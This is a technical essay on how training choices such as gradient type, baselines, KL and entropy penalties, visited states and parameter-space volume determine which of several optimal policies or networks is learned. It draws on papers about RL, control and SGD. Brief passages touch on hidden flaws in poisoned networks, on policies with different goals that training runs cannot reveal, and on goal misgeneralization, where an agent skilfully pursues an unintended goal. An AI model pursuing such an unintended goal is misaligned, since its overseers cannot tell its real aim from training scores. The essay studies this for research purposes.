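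Sampling changes the natural gradient far more. To get the right average, the program has to divide the reward by the probability of the action it tried, so rare actions produce very large updates. With a step size of 1, one trip to the right raises the probability of going right from 30% to 92%, while one trip to the left instead would have raised the probability of going left from 50% to 88%. With very large steps, the first success determines the final behaviour, so 62.5% of robots would always go left and 37.5% would always go right. With exact gradients, a single robot mixed the two actions in those proportions.

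Committing to an action this quickly can also reduce reward. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of choosing an inferior action forever, and that the plain softmax gradient does not have this problem. If the right corridor were worth only 0.95, a robot trained with the sampled natural gradient could still end up always choosing it.

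Many programs subtract a baseline from the reward before updating, traditionally to reduce noise. This doesn't change the average update. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tested two baselines on a problem with three actions, one above and one below the value that minimizes noise. Both gave equally noisy gradients, but the lower one made the program more likely to repeat whatever it had just tried, while a sufficiently high one led every run to the optimal policy. When the baseline is high, an ordinary reward falls below it, so the update makes the program less likely to repeat that action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the sampled natural gradient reaches an optimal policy if the baseline is the policy's expected return.

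A baseline also affects how the balance between left and right changes after the robot has solved the task. Without one, every successful trip still changes the scores, so the balance drifts at random even when the robot almost never turns back. If the baseline equals the expected return, successful trips no longer change the scores, and the balance stays roughly where it is.

### Breaking the tie through the objective

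An engineer can instead change the objective so that it has only one best policy, for example by adding a bonus for entropy. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) states that with a bonus of strength τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(reward/τ). Left and right then get equal probabilities, whatever the starting policy was. With τ at 0.1, each has a probability just under one half, and the robot turns back about twice in 100,000 trips.

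Another way is to penalize KL divergence from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Equally rewarded actions keep their starting ratio, so the robot's ratio is again 5 to 3. The natural gradient passes through this same policy at time 1/β.

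The penalty does much less to preserve right's share in a near-tie. If right is worth 0.95 and β is 0.01, left's advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁵, or about 148, and right's share falls to 0.4%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, in general, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best option once that option's lead is large enough compared with the penalty.

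The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new policy's choices, so dropping an action adds little to it. Forward KL averages over the starting policy's choices and becomes infinite if the new policy gives any of them zero probability. With a forward penalty and the same β, the policy in the same near-tie still chooses right about 5% of the time.

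### Language models with several correct answers

Developers face this problem when they train language models on mathematics or programming. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every correct solution method earns the same reward. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that such training commonly makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but the model's chance of solving it within many attempts often stalls or falls. In the paper's experiments, a reverse-KL penalty left the model with one style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty preserved several.

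*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) traces the loss of diversity to the same feedback that favours left in the robot example. GRPO, the popular algorithm it studies, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. On average, the more common of two correct methods gains on the other at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities. A method so rare that it seldom appears in a group has almost no chance to recover. In a toy model with three correct outputs, training ended with nearly all the probability on whichever output started with the most. When all three started equal, chance determined which one came to dominate.

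Dividing by the standard deviation makes the collapse faster. With exact gradients and a single question, it changes only the speed of training, so the robot would pass through the same policies and end at the same place, but the probability of going right would fall like 1/t instead of 1/√t.

Lochab and colleagues also trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, adding a penalty for uneven use of the correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on one attempt hardly changed (33.9%, compared with 34.1% for GRPO alone), but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 68.4% to 73.2%. This is good evidence that GRPO alone had discarded useful methods, though some individual gains come from only a few problems. The largest gain, about 13 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, is four problems out of 30.

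A plain entropy bonus did little for these models. It raised the 64-attempt figure by 0.2 to 2 points, and correct solutions shared more of their equations than under GRPO alone. This is probably because a language model has far more wrong answers than right ones, and the bonus rewards variety among all of them. With three right answers, a million wrong ones and τ at 0.1, the optimal policy would be right only 6% of the time. An even split among correct answers is optimal only in the limit as the bonus approaches zero, because the formula always leaves some probability on wrong answers, though Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus makes the split exactly optimal.

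In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive how the probability ratio of two outcomes changes under the plain softmax gradient. They conclude that maximizing expected return makes collapse inevitable with any optimizer. The natural gradient is a counterexample, since it maximizes the same expected return and keeps the ratio fixed. The paper also describes the ratio as growing exponentially, but for two tied actions it grows only like √t, because the gradient shrinks as the regret does.

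Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs is still useful, because it removes the most frequent outcome's advantage and gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one region, while the version with this change covered all four.

A KL penalty has had mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six strengths on a model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the variety of correct solutions at about its starting level, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same strength cut the share solved to 20.7%, while a method that replayed correct solutions found earlier in training reached 81.6%. The starting model already had varied solutions to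 PantryPlan, so staying close to it did little harm on that task.

Huang and colleagues report that accuracy itself eventually dropped sharply under five training recipes, two of which penalized divergence from a reference model. They argue that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to do well across many different questions. The robot example cannot show this effect because the robot faces only one question, so concentrating on one correct solution should be harmless.

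A network may also be unable to represent the policy that the theory predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small language models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Training with a KL penalty brought all eight randomly initialized models close to 100% valid outputs and close to zero entropy. The model of this type closest to the varied target distribution in forward KL produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. The rule that equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio assumes that the network can adjust each answer's probability separately, and these models could not.

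## Linear control: how the states visited in training decide

The robot's choice of corridor is visible during training. Razin and colleagues instead study policies that are all optimal in training and differ only in new situations. They work in linear control, where the equations are simple enough to work out which of infinitely many optimal policies gradient descent reaches. Their answer differs from the textbook answer for ordinary prediction.

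### The textbook case: the smallest solution

Suppose a program predicts a number as w₁ + 2w₂, and the right answer is 5. Infinitely many pairs (w₁, w₂) fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2), as in Zhao's example with the same coefficients, so a run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2).

This solution, (1, 2), has the smallest norm, or length. Every other solution adds a multiple of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), so every other solution is longer. The squared norm is 5 at (1, 2), 10 at (3, 1) and 25 at (5, 0). With more examples, each step is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so the weights stay in the span of the data, the set of all such sums. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this to prove that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in general.

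A run from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1) instead because, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains, gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that does not affect predictions on the training data. Adding a small penalty on the squared norm removes this dependence on the starting point. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent then ends close to the smallest-norm solution from any start. With a penalty of 0.05 times the squared norm, added to the squared error, it ends at about (0.99, 1.98).

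In 2017, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proved a similar result for classification when a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate two classes of examples. Under the usual losses, no finite weights are optimal, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, which is as far as possible from the nearest example. This happens because the loss falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples eventually supply almost all the gradient.

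Here the starting point does not affect the limit, but convergence is very slow. The remaining error in direction typically shrinks as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. *Position* (2026) describes later work by Lyu and Li, who extended the result to a class of deep networks and observed that margins kept growing on standard image datasets.

In both results, the examples are fixed before training starts. A controller differs because its own actions help determine which states it meets.

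### Five tanks in a ring

In a linear control problem, the state is a list of numbers x, and the next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the controller's action and the matrices A and B describe the system. The controller is a matrix K that sets u = Kx. Razin and colleagues analyse a version in which the cost of a run is the sum of the squared norms of the states over H steps, with no penalty on the actions.

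For example, five tanks stand in a ring, and the state lists how far each tank's water level is from its target. Without control, each deviation moves to the next tank at every step, and tank 5's moves to tank 1. The controller can add or remove any amount of water in any tank. Its matrix has 25 entries, each giving the adjustment to one tank per unit of deviation in the same tank or another.

Suppose every training run starts with one unit too much in tank 1. The best controller cancels the whole deviation at the first step. Its total cost is 1, which no controller can avoid because it comes from the starting state. Cancelling the deviation fixes the five entries that respond to tank 1. The other twenty respond to tanks 2 to 5, which never deviate during training under an optimal controller, so those entries can take any value without changing the training cost.

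We can test how well a controller extrapolates by starting it with one unit in each of the other tanks in turn. Razin and colleagues use two measures: the optimality measure is the average squared deviation left after one step, and the cost measure is the average excess cost over the whole run. They divide each by the score of a baseline controller that handles tank 1 perfectly and ignores the rest. A ratio of 1 means the trained controller extrapolates no better than the baseline, and 0 means it handles every start perfectly.

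### Why the gradient corrects tanks that training never started from

Training starts with K = 0, so the controller does nothing and the unit of water travels round the ring, completing four laps when H = 20. Removing a little of the water at any tank would lower the cost at every later step. The gradient therefore includes a correction for each tank the water passes through, proportional to the number of steps remaining.

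The water is in tank 1 at times 0, 5, 10 and 15, with 20, 15, 10 and 5 steps remaining, which add up to 50. The totals for the other tanks are only slightly lower. With Razin and colleagues' step size, which is 0.01 here, a single update makes the controller cancel all of a deviation in tank 1 and most of a deviation anywhere else. The training cost is then at its minimum, so training stops.

| Tank | Steps remaining, summed over visits | Deviation cancelled after one large step | Deviation cancelled after many tiny steps |
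|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 46 | 92% | 42% |
| 3 | 42 | 84% | 28% |
| 4 | 38 | 76% | 20% |
| 5 | 34 | 68% | 14% |

For a ring of D tanks, Razin and colleagues prove that both ratios are at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)². With five tanks and 20 steps, this bound is about 0.10. The actual ratios are smaller, about 0.05 for the optimality measure and 0.02 for the cost measure. The bound shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, because each tank's total gets closer to that of tank 1.

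However, the bound holds only for that step size. With tiny steps, the controller gets better at cancelling the deviation in tank 1 as training continues, so less and less water reaches the later tanks. The last column of the table comes from solving the equations numerically for infinitely small steps, which gives an optimality ratio of about 0.56, more than ten times as high as after the single large step. Both controllers are optimal in training and came from the same system, starting state and starting controller.

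Neither the large step nor tiny steps produce the smallest-norm solution. Razin and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm optimal controller is the baseline, which does not respond to any start it was not trained on. In the ring, its squared norm is 1, compared with 3.59 for the controller from the large step and about 1.31 for the one from tiny steps. The argument about the span of the data still applies, but the data now include every state the system passed through, not just the starting states. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimizes some other measure of complexity.

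### Systems that do not explore

Now suppose water stays in its tank unless the controller moves it. A run that starts with a deviation in tank 1 never produces one in tank 2, so the gradient contains no correction for tank 2. A controller trained this way does nothing about a deviation in tank 2, so the deviation lasts for the whole run.

Razin and colleagues prove in general that a controller trained from K = 0 applies no control to any state perpendicular to all the states visited in training. This holds at every point in training and for any step size. Training from a different starting controller would leave its initial response in those directions unchanged, as in regression. Exploration is therefore necessary for extrapolation in these problems, but in the ring the amount of extrapolation can vary a lot even when the system explores everything.

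Extrapolation also depends on the cost function, and can improve when the cost measures less of the state. If the cost depends only on the level in tank 1, the travelling water adds to it once per lap, and removing the water anywhere on the lap reduces the cost by the same amount. The gradient then corrects all five tanks equally, and training reaches a controller that handles every start perfectly. Because the five corrections stay equal throughout training, tiny steps also reach this controller, though slowly.

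Penalizing the controller's actions can remove the tie between optimal controllers. Suppose the cost includes the squared size of each adjustment and runs continue forever. In the ring, the best controller then cancels only about 62% of a deviation at each step, and the other 38% moves on. An optimal run now passes through every tank, so the training cost determines the right response to all of them and only one controller is optimal. If the water stays in its tank, the same penalty leaves infinitely many optimal controllers, because an optimal run never leaves tank 1.

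### Random systems

The ring is a convenient special case. To find out what is typical, Razin and colleagues draw each entry of A at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. With probability 1, an uncontrolled run of D steps in such a system explores every direction. They prove that one gradient step of size η lowers the expected error in the untrained directions by a fraction of at least

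ηH(H − 1)/D.

The proof holds only for tiny steps, with η at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)(4H − 1)!!). The double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to 4H − 1, which is about 650 million for H = 5. When D is also 5, the guaranteed improvement is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability instead of on average, but 90% probability requires more than 12,000 dimensions even when H is 2. Both versions cover only the first gradient step and the optimality measure. They show that the effect goes in the right direction but give almost no information about its size.

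Razin and colleagues trained controllers for five-dimensional systems with runs of five steps, repeating each setting 20 times. As the theory predicts, the controllers did not extrapolate when deviations stayed in place, and they extrapolated substantially but imperfectly in the ring and in random systems. Random systems often did worse than the ring, which the theory does not explain. Extending the runs to eight steps improved extrapolation, but much longer runs made training unstable.

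### Pendulums and quadcopters

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated nonlinear systems. In one, the network had to balance a pendulum upright. During training, the pendulum started from only two angles, half a radian (about 29°) to either side of upright. An untrained network applies almost no torque, so early in training the pendulum falls through lower positions.

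The trained network then brought the pendulum to within about 0.04 radians of upright from each of five new starts, including hanging straight down. By adding a term to the objective, Razin and colleagues trained another network of the same design that balanced the pendulum from the two training starts but left it hanging down when it began at the five new ones. This second network behaved as if it had a different goal for each set of starts, and nobody could tell that from its training runs.

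The results for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, are more mixed. It was trained to hover at 1 metre, starting from seven positions between 0.75 and 1.25 metres high. Razin and colleagues describe extrapolation to lower starting heights as near-perfect, based on average cost relative to a network trained to fail there. But of five test flights from half a metre, three ended within about 4 centimetres of the right height, one reached only 0.88 metres, and one was back at half a metre and falling at over 3 metres per second. In another experiment, the drone was still falling at the end of all five flights that started at a quarter of a metre.

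These experiments don't establish that exploration was the cause, because they include no comparable system that fails to explore. A third quadcopter experiment even provides some evidence against it. The training starts were half a metre to the side of the target, apart from one at the target itself. The drone also got close to the target from starts up to 1.25 metres to the side, although it was often still tilted and moving when the flight ended. An uncontrolled drone falls straight down, so free fall cannot have taken it that far out. Razin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration. Another possibility is that the network's architecture extends a response learned at one distance to larger ones, whether or not the drone has visited them.

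### What later work adds

Architecture can also affect which states a system visits. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) uses a toy model to study the hypothesis that a network's design and initial weights determine how it explores before training. If they do, two networks given the same task and the same starting states could still receive different training data.

Architecture also affects training. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, analyse small neural controllers for a system with a single state variable. They show that adjusting the network's weights changes the controller's gains (how strongly it responds to deviations) along a different path from adjusting the gains directly. Under their conditions, training still converges to the optimal gains. In an underdetermined problem, a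 different path could lead to a different controller, but their theorem does not cover that case.

The states visited also depend on whether the controller learns by acting or by copying. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained two identical networks to steer a moving mass to a target. One learned by controlling the mass, and the other by copying a trained network's responses to random inputs. They ended with similar control rules. But partway through training, the copying network became much worse at steering the mass. When it later recovered, its training loss had improved only slightly, so if training had stopped before the recovery, the loss would have been little indication of how badly the network controlled the mass.

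An engineer can also arrange exploration deliberately, without having to change how success is measured. *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (2025) recommends generating training states with a separate reference controller, possibly a random one, that explores widely, so that the learned controls work from a variety of states. Razin and colleagues suggest choosing the starting states for the same purpose.

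A record of every state a system visited in training, including those from its early failures, would therefore help predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. In the ring, the response to tank 5 comes entirely from runs in which the controller had not yet learned to cancel the deviation in tank 1. The final controller never lets the water get that far, so its own training runs would not show where that response came from.

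## Random search against gradient descent: does volume explain the choice?

In the ring of tanks, the path of training determined how the controller responded to starting states it had not seen in training. According to the volume hypothesis, the path matters much less for ordinary neural networks. Suppose a million settings of a network's parameters fit the training data, and 990,000 of them compute a simple rule that also works on new data, while the other 10,000 compute something that fails there. Guessing settings at random until one fit would produce the simple rule 99% of the time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds the simple rule about as often, because good solutions fill more of parameter space, and that it is mainly a faster way to reach them.

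If volume explains the choice, predicting what training selects requires knowing the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, but few details of the training. Researchers have tested this by comparing networks found by random search with networks found by gradient descent. In most direct comparisons, gradient descent does better, though the size of its advantage depends on the amount of data and the starting weights.

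### What the hypothesis claims

The basin volume of a solution is the amount of parameter space around it in which the loss stays below some cutoff. A closely related quantity is the probability that a network drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize training falls in that region.

"Basin" can also mean the set of starting points from which training reaches a given solution. If the starting point is random, the probability that it falls in this set is by definition the probability that training reaches the solution. The volume hypothesis is therefore the claim that the two kinds of basin are roughly proportional in size.

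Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the claim that volume explains the choice. In the strongest version, training works like ideal Bayesian inference, so the probability of reaching a network depends only on its initial probability and its loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. Within a single valley, for example, gradient descent corrects errors along steep directions exponentially faster than along shallow ones, so the networks don't spread out as this version requires.

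A weaker version compares whole regions. If A and B are two regions with low training loss, the odds that training ends in A rather than B are

(volume of A / volume of B) × (average density in A / average density in B).

A region's volume is its initial probability, and a point's density is how many times more likely training has made it than it was at the start. Before training, every density is 1, so only volume matters. The weaker hypothesis is that the volume ratio still outweighs the density ratio at the end of training. For example, if region A has 1,000 times the volume of region B, and training favours points in B by a factor of ten, training is still 100 times as likely to end in A as in B. Counting arguments about the goals of advanced models depend on a similar link between how common something is and how often training produces it.

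Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the link between large volume and good performance on new data to simplicity. Random networks compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A guesser needs about 1/p tries to find a function with probability p, and so in effect chooses among about 1/p candidates. The number of examples needed to choose well among that many grows only with log(1/p), which is about 14 for a one-in-a-million function. Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. On this account, large volume helps only when the correct function is simple for the network to express.

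### How to measure a region in a million dimensions

The standard method for estimating the volume comes from the 2020 paper *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. A program starts at the trained network, picks many random directions in parameter space and searches along each one for the distance r at which the loss crosses the cutoff. With n parameters, the estimated volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The method counts only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the region.

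Because a ball's volume in n dimensions scales with the nth power of its radius, volume is extremely sensitive to distance when n is large. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. In 31 million dimensions, the same 1% increase multiplies it by a number with about 134,000 digits.

It also makes the average very hard to estimate. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 unit from the solution along half the axes and 10 units along the other half. Almost every random direction mixes all the axes and meets the edge at about 1.4 units, because the short axes limit the distance. A ball of the same volume would have a radius of √10, or about 3.2, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of roughly 10^350. The average over all directions is still correct, but it comes almost entirely from directions too rare for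 anyone ever to draw.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem with importance sampling. They stretch the random directions towards those where the loss changes slowly, then divide by a factor that exactly compensates for the stretching. In the example, stretching the long axes ten times as much as the short ones turns the region into a ball, and a single sample then gives the exact volume. For large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores to judge which directions are flat. The result is still probably too low, but it is very unlikely to be much too high. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so a larger estimate is nearly always better.

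They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, and defined the region by behaviour instead of loss, as the set of networks whose predictions stay within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the trained model's. The estimated probability of drawing such a network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. That is nearly 12 digits per parameter, while a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven. The excess could arise because the method underestimates the probability, or because training moved the weights to values that were very improbable at the start.

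### Networks found by chance

These odds are too low to find a language model by guessing, so the direct tests use small problems or approximations. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether random search finds the same functions as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, so there were about 10^30 possible functions.

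The random samples were a million draws from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes infinitely wide random networks exactly. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random samples. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples.

This agreement is striking, but it is less detailed than a match over hundreds of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so 100 numbers, one error rate per image, nearly determine the probability of every function. The match therefore mostly shows that both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so two networks that counted as the same function could still differ on unfamiliar inputs, as two robots can differ when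 the lamp turns red.

A third method matched SGD less well. Mingard and colleagues sampled from a model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs ended in a function that this method also found. They suspect that the difference in step size explains the gap. Step size also made a large difference in the ring of tanks.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every weight of a small image network uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. This random search is feasible only with very little data. A coin-flipping classifier would fit 16 examples of two classes about once in 65,536 tries, and each further example doubles the expected number of tries. The paper reported that with 2 to 32 training examples, random search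 did about as well as SGD on new images, even though the same architecture could fit the training images and get all 10,000 test images wrong.

In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues explained that they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without that restriction, SGD does much better than guessing, because most networks found by guessing have higher loss.

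Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison also depends on the size of SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. The networks found by random search averaged 82.8% test accuracy. Those trained by SGD averaged 83.6% when the starting weights were between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, and 96.3% with the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice.

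The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guessing. In these networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the chosen class stays the same. But when the weights are large, the outputs are large, and the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training image is on the right side of the boundary. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD stops with some images barely on the right side. When the weights are smaller, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the nearest examples, as in the results on maximum-margin separators.

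Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found. Although these networks already fitted all the training images, further training improved almost all of them on new images. Gradient descent therefore moves to a small subset of the networks that fit, one that does unusually well on new images. Widening the networks improved SGD's results and did little for guessing, while adding layers generally made guessing worse and made SGD worse or no better. So the architecture also contributes its own bias, which was harmful in these experiments.

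Sixteen images is very few. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that networks from the largest regions generally outperform those that SGD finds, especially when the networks are narrow.

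Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results by varying the amount of data. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each fixed at +1 or −1, so volume can be measured by counting networks. Their program moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the strength with which it avoids each one shows how many networks have that combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

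The table shows their results for the basic design on images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The "random" column is the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit every training image. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the random networks' error rate divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
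|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap in accuracy shrinks, from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. But any gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Measured by relative error rates, the advantage of gradient descent grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST, and the deeper and wider designs showed the same pattern. With small batches, the MNIST results were mixed. Gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead in every design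 at 600 images, so the experiment doesn't show that the gap ever closes. Networks with two-valued weights also need a modified form of gradient descent, which may behave differently from the usual form.

### Flat and sharp minima

Researchers call a minimum flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. A common view is that flat minima generalize better. Flat minima also have larger volumes, so this view would explain why a preference for volume gives good results.

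The usual evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from "poisoned" networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally, and trained another with an extra term that rewarded failure on a set of held-out images. The second network ended with a smaller volume. They could detect the difference using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike, so the method might one day help to find hidden flaws. The result is weaker as support for the volume hypothesis, since it shows that one bad solution has a small volume but not that ordinary training avoids it for that reason.

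Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, made a more informative comparison by adding correct data instead of poison. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images got 67.5% of the test images right, and one trained on all 60,000 got 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but the less accurate network had the larger volume, measured using the loss on those 60. So gradient descent on the 60 images found the solution with the larger volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

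Part of the difference may come from how volume is measured, because a network trained specifically on 60 images will tend to have a loss on them far below the cutoff, so its weights can change more before the loss crosses it. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions. In modular arithmetic, and in a task of classifying points on a spiral, training on larger datasets sometimes produced solutions with less volume than others that also fit the data. They suggest that many small solutions might together fill more space than a few large ones. This is possible, but they did not count the solutions, and if this explanation is allowed, measurements of single solutions can hardly refute the hypothesis.

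The evidence supports the common view better when the training set is fixed. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for flat minima, produced larger volumes and slightly higher test accuracy. The two findings are compatible because changing the optimizer and adding data select among solutions in different ways.

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. Fan and colleagues saw the volume around their networks shrink steadily as the networks grokked modular arithmetic. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* concludes that solutions which generalize fill more of the space in such tasks, and that gradient-based training gets trapped among solutions that don't, like a liquid cooled too fast to crystallize. Both could be right, since Fan and colleagues measured the volume around single networks and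 the other study estimated the total volume for all networks with a given performance. If so, random sampling would beat an early-stopped run of gradient descent on these tasks, though it would take too much computation to be practical.

A long-standing objection is that networks can compute the same function yet differ in flatness. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should return the input unchanged. With a loss of (ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, but the steepest curvature of the loss is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). In larger networks, scaling one layer up and the next one down can have the same effect. The low-loss region in this example also has infinite area, because its width shrinks only in proportion to 1/a as a grows.

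Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite volumes by measuring volume as probability under the initial distribution, where very large weights are rare and the total is 1. Adding up the probability of all the parameter settings that compute a function also solves the rescaling problem, because the sum includes every rescaled copy. The result depends on the initial distribution, which an engineer chooses.

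Rescaling still affects gradient descent. With a step size of 0.1, each step near (1, 1) multiplies a small error by 0.6, so training settles there. Near (10, 0.1), each step multiplies it by about −19, so training moves away. Gradient descent can therefore be biased toward flat solutions simply because it is unstable at sharp ones. A study described in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* supports this account. This bias differs from a bias toward volume because stability depends on the steepest direction, while volume depends on all of them.

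### From classifiers to policies

Nearly all these tests use small classifiers with a fixed set of examples. The two policy problems worked through earlier are simple enough to check by hand, and in both, volume is a poor predictor of which policy training selects.

Suppose we pick controllers for the ring of tanks at random, drawing each of the 25 entries independently around zero, until one handles a deviation in tank 1 almost perfectly. The training cost hardly depends on the twenty entries for the other tanks, so they stay random. On average, such a controller doesn't help with deviations in the other tanks, and its random adjustments make it slightly worse than the baseline that ignores those tanks. Gradient descent did better because it learned from states that the system passed through on the way to a solution, whereas random search has no intermediate steps to learn from.

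At the junction, the plain and natural policy gradients lead from the same starting point to different policies. The optimal region of parameter space is the same for both, so volume cannot explain the difference. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that natural-gradient methods weaken the effect of volume, because they measure distance between functions and so partly undo the architecture's tendency to give simple functions more volume in parameter space. They offer this as a possible reason why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD, but do not test it.

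*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) is the closest thing to a large test on policies. It searched for improved language models by guessing. Gan and Isola added small random numbers to all the weights of pretrained models and scored each altered copy on a task. The share of copies that improved rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then combined the answers of the best 50 copies by vote. On mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. Some of the gain came from better formatting of answers, and voting among 50 copies has an advantage over using a single model's answer.

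Guessing worked only because gradient descent had already supplied a good starting point. Gan and Isola describe good solutions as rare around an untrained network. In a small model of curves, they found that the earlier training also determined which solutions lay nearby. After training on several kinds of curve, random changes to the weights produced many different continuations of a line, but after training only on straight lines, the model already continued the line almost perfectly and the changes added nothing. For a pretrained model, the relevant volume is therefore the volume near the starting weights, and the solutions that are common there can differ from those that are common in parameter space as a whole.

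The changes that improved a copy most on one task tended to make it worse at others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. A developer who chose a single copy by its mathematics score could get any of many different models, and would have to test it on other tasks to find out which.

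## CoinRun and mazes: two goals that earn the same reward

A good training score also may not show which goal an agent has learned, as researchers first demonstrated in simple video games. Agents with excellent training scores still played skilfully in new levels but headed for the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in new situations, but it pursues a goal that earned reward in training and was not the intended one.

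### The coin at the end of the level

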